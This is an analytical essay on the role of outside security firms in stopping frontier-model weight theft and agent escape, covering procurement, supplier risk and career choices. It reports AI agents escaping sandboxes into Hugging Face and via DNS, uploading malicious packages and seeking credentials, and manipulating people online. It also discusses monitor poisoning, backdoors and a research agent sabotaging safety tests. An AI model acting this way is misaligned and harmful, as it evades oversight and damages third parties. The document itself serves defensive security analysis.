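A firm that sells only to frontier labs needs a large contract from each of them. With five customers, it would have to charge each $6 million a year to earn $30 million.

Frontier labs, the customers a containment firm most wants, are also unusually able to do without it. *There's only one kind of tool security teams should be building*, an essay on the security industry, argues that most companies should buy their main security tools because maintaining a tool usually costs far more than writing it, experts are scarce, and a vendor learns from attacks on many customers. But the essay lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the exceptions, because AI makes their already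 strong engineering teams much faster.

*The changing buy vs. build calculus for security* goes further in arguing for building tools in-house. It estimates, without giving data, that AI multiplies engineers' output by five to ten. By its criteria, a product is worth buying in 2026 only if it needs almost no maintenance, is easy for AI agents to operate, and supplies expertise the customer wouldn't hire full-time. The last criterion gives containment firms their best chance of a sale, because a lab may need someone who can shield a server room or verify a kernel, but not every year.

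OpenAI says in its technical report that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it developed its own tools to test its research environments and to stop evaluations across the company. Independent review has to come from outside the lab, and OpenAI also brought in outsiders to check its account of events. The security company CrowdStrike had helped since the early days of the response, according to a July update from OpenAI (2026), and METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour.

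### Security review

OpenAI evaluates suppliers through penetration tests, questionnaires, architecture reviews, hardware analysis and interviews, according to its job advertisement for a *Vendor Security Program Manager*. The role calls for knowledge of ISO 27001, NIST 800-53 and SOC 2, all widely used security standards or audit frameworks. A startup that already has the usual certificates can answer many of the questions quickly, but it still has to pass the penetration test.

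The contract adds continuing duties. OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* require a supplier to report an actual or suspected incident in writing within 48 hours of discovering it. That may be too slow against AI agents, since Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems. Under OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, subcontractors must protect every system, person and process that handles confidential data, and must assign a qualified person or team to oversee this. At a ten-person startup, that could take up much of one person's job.

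The draft SL5 standard is stricter. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to assess a component before choosing it, before accepting it and before every update. A firm that updated its product weekly would require 52 assessments a year, so it would do better to release updates rarely and keep urgent fixes small. The draft also extends checks to the supplier's own suppliers and their suppliers.

Secrecy makes the review harder for both sides. The lab doesn't want to give network diagrams to a company that might be hacked, and the company can't show that its product fits a network it has never seen. Publishing the code helps, because the lab can then try the product on its own machines without revealing anything. If the company needs to know more, the lab can share some figures or let a few vetted engineers work on site.

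### Trial and integration

A large deployment can expose faults that a small trial would miss. If a security program crashes once every ten years on an average machine, a customer with 20 machines would see about two crashes a year, while a lab with 100,000 machines would see about 27 a day. The firm has to show that these crashes don't create a way out of containment or stop important work, preferably on the lab's own custom software.

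Labs often object more to research delays than to the price. Under tight security, researchers may have to wait for permission to run an experiment or install a tool, or for someone to clear a false alarm that has locked their workspace. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day, the lab loses the work of about 31 people. Safety researchers may be slowed the most, because much of their work is running varied experiments on the most capable models.

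For the first few weeks of a trial, the product can record what it would have blocked without blocking anything, which lets the lab measure how much legitimate work it would interrupt. If the lab runs a million jobs a day and the product would wrongly stop 0.1 percent of them, researchers would lose 1,000 jobs a day. The firm can then adjust the rules and begin blocking in one part of the network.

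An incident can also change how much delay a lab will tolerate. TechCentral.ie reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced strict controls on its testing infrastructure even though some would slow its research. The earlier, looser controls had reflected OpenAI's view of how to balance security against usefulness. A firm can't plan its sales around incidents, but a product that is ready when one happens has a much better chance of being adopted.

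### Operation and exit

Once a product is running, the lab and its supplier will both find flaws in it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws that it or its AI agents find in other people's software. JFrog, which makes the package service that OpenAI's agents used to escape, fixed the reported flaws by the end of July 2026 and titled its statement *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026).

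JFrog repaired its product quickly, but OpenAI still removed it from the research environment because it no longer wanted a shared service there with a route to the internet. Even after a supplier fixes its code, the customer may decide that no product should have that access.

The lab also needs to be able to stop using the product, because if the startup that supplies it closes, there may be nobody to repair it. For custom-built critical components, Thiergart and colleagues advise keeping the source code, build scripts and tests. A lab could ask a supplier to deposit the same material with a third party, which would release it if the supplier failed. The lab should also practise removing the product, to check that no other control depends on it.

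### The risk that suppliers add

Every supplier is a possible way into the lab, and security products often need more access than other software. They may inspect traffic, hold credentials or run on every machine. OpenAI's agents got out through a supplier's product in July, and Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through ordinary business software. In TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that a company's security can be no better than its weakest vendor's. That is a fair warning about any product connected to the model weights, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a lab can keep a weak vendor's software away from them.

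The number of suppliers matters less than how the lab arranges their products. If an attacker can reach the weights through either of two equally risky products, adding the second almost doubles the risk. If the attacker has to defeat both, and the products fail independently, the second sharply reduces the risk. This is why the SL5 draft can restrict suppliers while also calling for encryption devices from two different suppliers on the same link.

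RAND's SL5 benchmark would allow software only from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source. The SL5 draft is more open to outside suppliers. It reserves custom development for critical components with unacceptable supply-chain risk, and recommends using several suppliers where the market offers them.

Building everything in-house has its own risks. A frontier lab uses a lot of software, some of it maintained by individual volunteers, and replacing it all would require hiring many more engineers. Any of those engineers could plant a flaw, although code reviews would catch some attempts. In-house tools also have far fewer users than popular products, so their flaws tend to stay hidden longer.

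Suppose each organisation that uses a program has a 1 percent chance per year of noticing and reporting a particular flaw. If only one lab uses the program, there is a 95 percent chance that the flaw will go unreported for five years. If the program is a product with 500 customers, there is less than a 1 percent chance that the flaw will go unreported for even one year.

Having many users helps most with finding faults that show up in normal use, and much less with finding those that only a skilled attacker would look for. JFrog's package service was widely used, yet OpenAI's models found nine previously unknown flaws in the version that customers run themselves, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. Ordinary customers rarely look for flaws of this kind. If each customer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one in a year,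 500 customers together would have a 0.5 percent chance.

Labs can now use their own models to search private code for flaws, which further weakens the case for buying an outside product. Suppliers can do the same with public models or through the labs' programmes for defenders. The stronger argument for a specialist product is that its maker has seen how similar systems fail at other organisations.

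A lab can compare the risk that a product removes with the risk it adds. Suppose the lab faces a 10 percent chance of a serious breach each year, and a product would lower this to 8 percent but add an independent 1 percent risk of its own. The total falls to about 8.9 percent, so the product is worth considering. If the product lowered the original risk to only 9.5 percent, the total would rise to about 10.4 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, but products that need little access do better in this comparison. A device that only counts bytes on a copy of the network signal adds much less risk than a cloud service that reads the lab's logs.

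### What the market has paid for

Demand for products that protect AI models has been modest. The Information reported that HiddenLayer, which sells software to defend models against attacks on their accuracy or performance, had passed $5 million in annualised revenue. HiddenLayer told potential investors that it aimed to reach $10 million by the end of 2024 and to triple that during 2025. The buyers in the article were corporate IT departments, so these figures are weak evidence of what frontier labs would spend on containment.

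OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced on March 9 (OpenAI, 2026), is another imperfect guide. Promptfoo makes software that tests AI applications for problems such as data leaks and misuse of tools, and more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used it. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies running AI agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the deal as part of a push to reduce corporate customers' risks, and notes that the companies did not disclose the terms. The purchase shows that a lab will buy a security firm to improve a product it sells, but it is weaker evidence that a lab will buy one to contain its own models.

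An acquisition also affects the firm's other customers. A rival lab might hesitate to send details of its weaknesses to a company that OpenAI owns. Open-source code reduces this problem because the rival can run the software itself, but the rival would still depend on a competitor for improvements unless someone else took over the project.

Such acquisitions are a small share of security deals. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports 426 security mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13, or 3 percent, involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

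Investors have recently put far more money into AI security than you would expect from HiddenLayer's revenue. Cathedral, which is less than a year old, has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). It sells to the US government and to companies generally, so it doesn't depend on a handful of labs. A containment firm could likewise sell to banks or government agencies first and adapt its product for labs later.

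### The Cathedral dispute

On October 26, 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic had not hired Cathedral, but Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, according to the summary in Inc. Russia.

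Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or weights, and that it had seen no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

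Cathedral responded that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. It had reported its findings in early October and notified the makers of the affected software. It argued in its report that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations.

Both companies had reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells security services, which an alarming report helps to advertise. Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only hours before the news broke. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software much better. Other security researchers said the intrusion exploited a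 basic failing in third-party software and was not a sophisticated AI attack.

Infobae argues that each lab is like two companies, one that guards its models closely and one that runs on the same office software as everyone else. The Cathedral case fits this description, but it doesn't show that the models are secure, because nothing in the published accounts indicates that Cathedral tried to reach the weights. In July, three researchers from another startup, Hacktron AI, reached OpenAI's internal code repository, which is closer to the models than a sales system is.

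### How outsiders get heard

In response to Cathedral's report, Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. A bug bounty therefore gives outsiders a working way to report a specific flaw. OpenAI runs one too, which offers cash rewards and promises legal protection for people who test in good faith.

The rewards are too small to support a company. OpenAI paid Hacktron's researchers $6,500, and they had spent up to $3,000 on AI models. That left them at least $3,500, or about $1,200 each. A startup can gain much more by publishing its results, so it has a reason to make them sound dramatic, and the lab has a reason to limit what testers may do.

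Labs can also misjudge an outsider's findings. In 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed Anthropic that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The company first closed the report as an out-of-scope model safety issue, then acknowledged its mistake, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Rehberger suggested restricting Claude's connections to the user's own account. Even after Anthropic had accepted the report, Prompt Armor was able to use essentially the same route against a new product, Claude Cowork.

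Even when a lab invites outsiders in, it decides what they may examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study only the events of July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack but leaves out the May and June warnings and the July 19 alert.

None of these routes necessarily leads to a sale. A lab can fix a reported flaw without buying anything from the person who found it. A firm might have more success offering to check the repair. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that Anthropic needed independent verification that the attack paths were closed, which the lab can't provide for itself.

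### Papers, standards, cloud providers and insurers

A joint paper, such as the one Pattern Labs wrote with Anthropic on confidential inference, lets a firm learn what a lab needs and show other buyers that the lab took the firm seriously. Such a paper doesn't commit the lab to using the design.

A standard can influence several labs at once. Contributors acknowledged in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, and executives from startups such as Irregular, Tinfoil and Lucid Computing. The startups hear which requirements the labs consider realistic and can start building before the standard is final. But the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. It also specifies features rather than products, so a lab's own engineers could meet many of the requirements.

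A startup that sells through a cloud provider avoids part of the lab's security review, because the lab already depends on that provider. The provider can also test the product on very large systems. But the startup gives up some control over how the product develops, and the provider may build its own version. If the provider is Google, a rival lab would also be relying on a competitor for its security.

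*There’s only one kind of tool security teams should be building* says that insurers influence security by asking which tools a company uses and whether someone maintains and audits them. It warns that replacing recognised products with in-house tools could complicate a claim or invalidate a policy. This pressure would help established vendors more than startups. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk of a frontier model being stolen, because they have few past cases and most of the harm might fall on people other than the lab.

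### What other industries needed before they complied

Laws could create demand for outside security products where the market has not. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry groups set up these systems because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The study found that widespread compliance depended on four things: an overseer with authority and expertise, clear requirements, checks on whether companies met them, and penalties or lost benefits for those that didn't. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

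They also found that rules work better when the burden matches a company's risk and resources, and when the affected companies help to shape them. From this they developed four options for AI:

| Option | Who would take part | Expected security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
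| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on the case studies and interviews. They are plausible, but federal purchasing may be stronger than its medium rating suggests if every leading lab wants government contracts. It could also start without a new law, whereas government-enforced standards would need Congress to act.

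Two of the options, federal approval and industry certification, would require regular audits by third-party assessors, so labs would have to let some outsiders in. Under government-enforced standards, much of the checking would be government inspections and penetration tests. Outside firms could still sell products that helped labs pass, but only if labs found buying them cheaper or safer than building their own.

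Requirements also need to specify a result, such as a tested limit on outgoing data, and not just that the lab has a product in place. Otherwise a lab could satisfy an inspector with a sandbox that no capable attacker had ever tested. Checking results takes specialists, whom the labs also want to hire.

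## Whether outside firms are central or peripheral to stopping theft and escape

Asking which thefts and escapes would succeed without outside firms is a more useful way to judge their importance than looking at demand for security. A lab that has to show an inspector a tested limit on outgoing data can build the limit itself instead of buying it.

### The case for outside firms

Frontier models run on chips, network equipment and operating systems that the labs mostly don't make, so protecting a model always involves other companies. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, makes a broader argument by comparing AI to card payments. A payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and leaving all fraud prevention to the banks would miss the chance to stop some frauds earlier. An agent's request also passes through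 several companies' services, and each company could check it.

This comparison works better for agents than for weights. An agent that attacks another company has to use systems outside the lab, and in July 2026 Hugging Face cut off the agents on its servers. Weights normally stay with the lab and its cloud provider, so few other companies could notice a theft.

BlueDot also argues that a product spreads faster than a research paper, because a manager can buy it and a government can require something that is already on sale. One of the essay's two authors is building an AI safety company, and most of the products it suggests monitor, test or insure AI applications. Few would keep a frontier model contained. An earlier essay, *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, similarly advises people thinking of joining a lab for the sake of safety to try to build an ambitious company instead.

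A simple calculation makes a stronger case for outside firms than the career advice in either essay does. A thief who wants a frontier model can take it from whichever lab is easiest to rob. Suppose five labs have similar models, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year.

| Who halves their risk | Chance that at least one lab loses its weights that year |
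|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| One lab | 38% |
| All five labs | 23% |

If only one of the five labs improves its defences, the total risk of theft and escape barely changes. A lab has little commercial reason to give its best defences to rivals, although Anthropic did publish the code of Claude Code's sandbox. An outside firm, by contrast, earns more by selling to all five labs, but a flaw in its product could then expose them all at once.

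### The case for the labs

A security product helps only if a lab installs it, configures it and acts on its alerts. OpenAI exempted the package service from its network controls and let the agents' run continue after the June 2026 alert, and no supplier could have made either decision for it. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that rules will fail without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get around them can.

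The lab might also have got the same protection anyway. BlueDot replies that obvious gaps in a market can last for years. Shops could take card payments online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made this easy for programmers, didn't appear until 2010. BlueDot adds that even a six-month head start could matter. Its examples are all successes, though, and frontier labs have far more engineers than most companies that needed Stripe.

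How much an outside firm's product reduces risk depends heavily on how long the lab would have taken to build something equally good. Suppose the product lowers a lab's yearly risk of theft from 10 to 5 percent. If the lab would have taken six months, the product lowers the risk over those six months from about 5 to 2.5 percent. If the lab would have taken four years, it lowers the risk over those four years from about 34 to 19 percent. Outside firms therefore contribute most when they start work that takes years, such as influencing the design of a chip, and much less when they sell a microVM that a lab's own engineers could set up in a few weeks.

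Some of the hardest work, such as tuning monitors and attacking sandboxes, may also need the lab's own model.

### Harms that perfect isolation leaves in place

Even if nobody could copy the weights and no agent could leave its sandbox, an attacker or a model could still do serious damage.

An attacker who can't get a model's weights out may still be able to sabotage the model by getting harmful data in. Suppose 500 documents of 4 kB each, or 2 MB in total, are enough to corrupt a model. At 32 kB per second, the rate at which a terabyte of weights would take a year to leak, those documents would enter in about a minute, so limiting the volume of incoming data would not prevent the attack.

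The attacker could target the monitor instead of the model it watches, perhaps by using poisoned training examples to teach it to ignore any action that contains a certain phrase. A model that the lab trusts may be an even easier target if the lab guards it less. Sabotage doesn't give the attacker a model to use, so most thieves would have little interest in it, but it might appeal to a state that wanted to slow a rival. Sabotage can also lead to theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that poisoned data could make a model gather a lab's secrets and release them when someone triggers it.

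Outside firms can help with much of the data handling. They can build systems that record who supplied each file, detect later changes and let the lab remove a bad source before retraining. But they would need to test a frontier model to tell whether the data has already changed its behaviour.

An agent can do damage without escaping if its operator lets it send messages or publish code. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, refers to incidents in which Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, in May 2026, uploading hundreds of malicious packages and trying to obtain users' credentials. A rule that allows uploads to such a site allows malicious packages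 as well as useful ones.

An outside firm can supply a gateway that makes most jobs read-only and requires a person to approve each upload. The sites themselves can also watch for abuse. But the lab decides what its agents are allowed to do, and some harmful work looks legitimate. If a research agent deliberately writes a slightly faulty safety test, it uses only the permission it was given, so someone who understands the research has to find the fault.

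**Copying through outputs.** Distillation needs only the answers that a model gives its customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators made Claude reveal its reasoning, which is especially useful for training, by adding an instruction to each request. China has rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

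If each of those 151 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, the total was about 600 GB, all of it sent as ordinary replies to apparent customers. A sandbox or encrypted chip doesn't prevent this. A model trained on these replies is usually weaker than the original, but it probably lacks the original's safeguards.

The lab's own defences matter most here because the lab can see the requests and change the answers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described early evidence that new methods had cut copiers' data collection by around 90 to 99 percent, although a lab can't easily measure copying that it fails to detect. After a 90 percent cut, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still collect about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic had counted from all three companies in February.

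Outsiders can help by combining what different companies see. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) explains that copiers divide their requests among cloud providers, resellers and proxies so that no single company sees the whole campaign. A trusted intermediary could compare signs of abuse across these companies without access to any model. Tom's Hardware describes copiers who buy records of conversations from legitimate users, which an intermediary would have more trouble detecting because those users' accounts may show nothing unusual.

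**Leaks of research ideas.** Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's level each year, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A stolen technique can also improve every later model a rival trains, provided the rival has the chips and engineers to use it. The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to obtain such ideas, compared with 38 ways to obtain model weights in RAND's earlier study.

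| Type of route | Ways to steal weights | Ways to obtain ideas | Who mainly has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, credentials and access control | 15 | 10 | The lab's engineers, using standard products |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | The lab |
| Surveillance, wiretaps and other access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | The lab and inspection contractors |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Guards, building contractors and staff |
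| Suppliers | 3 | 4 | The lab and its suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Managers and staff |

Surveillance, physical access and human intelligence make up 57 percent of the routes to ideas and 39 percent of the routes to weights, though the comparison is approximate because the second list also reorganises some of the earlier routes. Six routes are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing a researcher into conversation. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes employees accidentally revealing something at a conference or party.

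RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. A contractor can divide the network and build access controls that stop an internal AI assistant from showing one team's secrets to another. Managers still have to decide who needs to know what, and the strictest levels may restrict researchers' travel and communication. Outside firms can also make leaks more likely, because each engineer who learns how a lab works could reveal it.

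### Theft by criminals

Without any outside suppliers, a lab couldn't keep out criminal groups (roughly RAND's SL3), because it would lose its operating systems, firewalls and much else. But established companies already sell these products, and a lab could usually replace any one supplier, so losing a new containment startup would make little difference.

Specialist firms are useful against this threat but mostly peripheral, because the remaining weaknesses are often the defender's own mistakes. The experts in RAND's study of research ideas judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, bad configurations and staff who are easily deceived. Buying more products won't fix those mistakes if nobody changes the settings. Outside testers help more because they find errors that a lab's staff have missed. Hacktron's researchers, for example, reached OpenAI's internal code repository.

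### Theft by states

Outside organizations are central to stopping theft by states. A lab can't add protected memory to an accelerator after buying it, and it has no intelligence service to tell it which foreign agency is preparing an attack. It couldn't reach SL5 without help from chipmakers and governments, however well it ran its own network.

How central an outside firm is depends on what it works on. A firm that sells another software sandbox does little against a state that can tamper with the hardware underneath. A firm or nonprofit matters more if it gets a security feature into the next generation of chips, because missing that generation could delay the feature by years. The SL5 Task Force is the clearest example of an outside group attempting this, although nobody yet knows whether chipmakers will adopt its requirements. Some experts also doubt that any system can seriously hinder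 a state's top-priority operations. If they are right, outside work would mainly make theft slower and more expensive.

### Escape by a model

The lab has the leading role in preventing escape because it can attack its sandboxes with its strongest models, read the models' reasoning, change their training and stop a run. OpenAI's own monitors and staff dealt with the DNS escape in September 2026, and their response would probably have been the same without outside security firms.

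An outside firm made a difference in the July intrusion, but it was the victim, Hugging Face. It detected the agents itself and cut them off on July 13, six days before OpenAI began stopping the evaluation. Without that detection, the agents might have had almost another week on its servers.

Outside firms can still help close off ways for agents to escape. An independent reviewer might have found the DNS route by listing every service the agents could reach. OpenAI's engineers could have made the same list, so the reviewer's main advantage would have been a fresh look at the network. For now, labs do the decisive work on preventing escape, and outside firms provide a valuable second check.

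### Whether to work inside a lab

People who want to prevent theft and escape have to decide where to work. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he acknowledges that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

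Bengio also has an organisation to staff. The letter promotes LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Employees have their own interests. *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, a CBS News interview, notes that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its staff millionaires.

Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, because competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. According to Rai, Benton wants companies to report incidents and near misses, meet minimum standards and let independent assessors confirm that they do. An employee can argue for such rules but can't independently assess their own company.

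Employees who stay at AI companies can also achieve something. OpenAI postponed its next model after its researchers raised safety concerns during testing, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets's summary of a Guardian report. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, important staff who stayed publicly shared Coxon's worries. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure works best when employees object inside and journalists and experts criticise from outside. Companies listen partly because they fear losing staff.

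However, employees who share information with outsiders take a risk. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal would frighten their remaining colleagues. OpenAI denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

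Bengio's argument is weaker for the people who guard a lab's servers than for safety researchers in general. If a security engineer leaves and the lab can't find a good replacement, the weights become easier to steal, and a theft would add another competitor to the race. But good containment might also make a lab more willing to train a dangerous model. Leaving to start a containment company doesn't avoid that problem, because the company would sell to the same labs.

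The careers organisation 80,000 Hours concluded in its 2024 update of *Should you work at a frontier AI company* that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. For containment, the role matters most. The people who configure a lab's network, build its monitors or decide when to stop a run have to work there, but outsiders can verify network gateways, draft standards or design tamper protection for chips, and can do so for several labs. Evaluators need enough independence to publish results that a lab dislikes.
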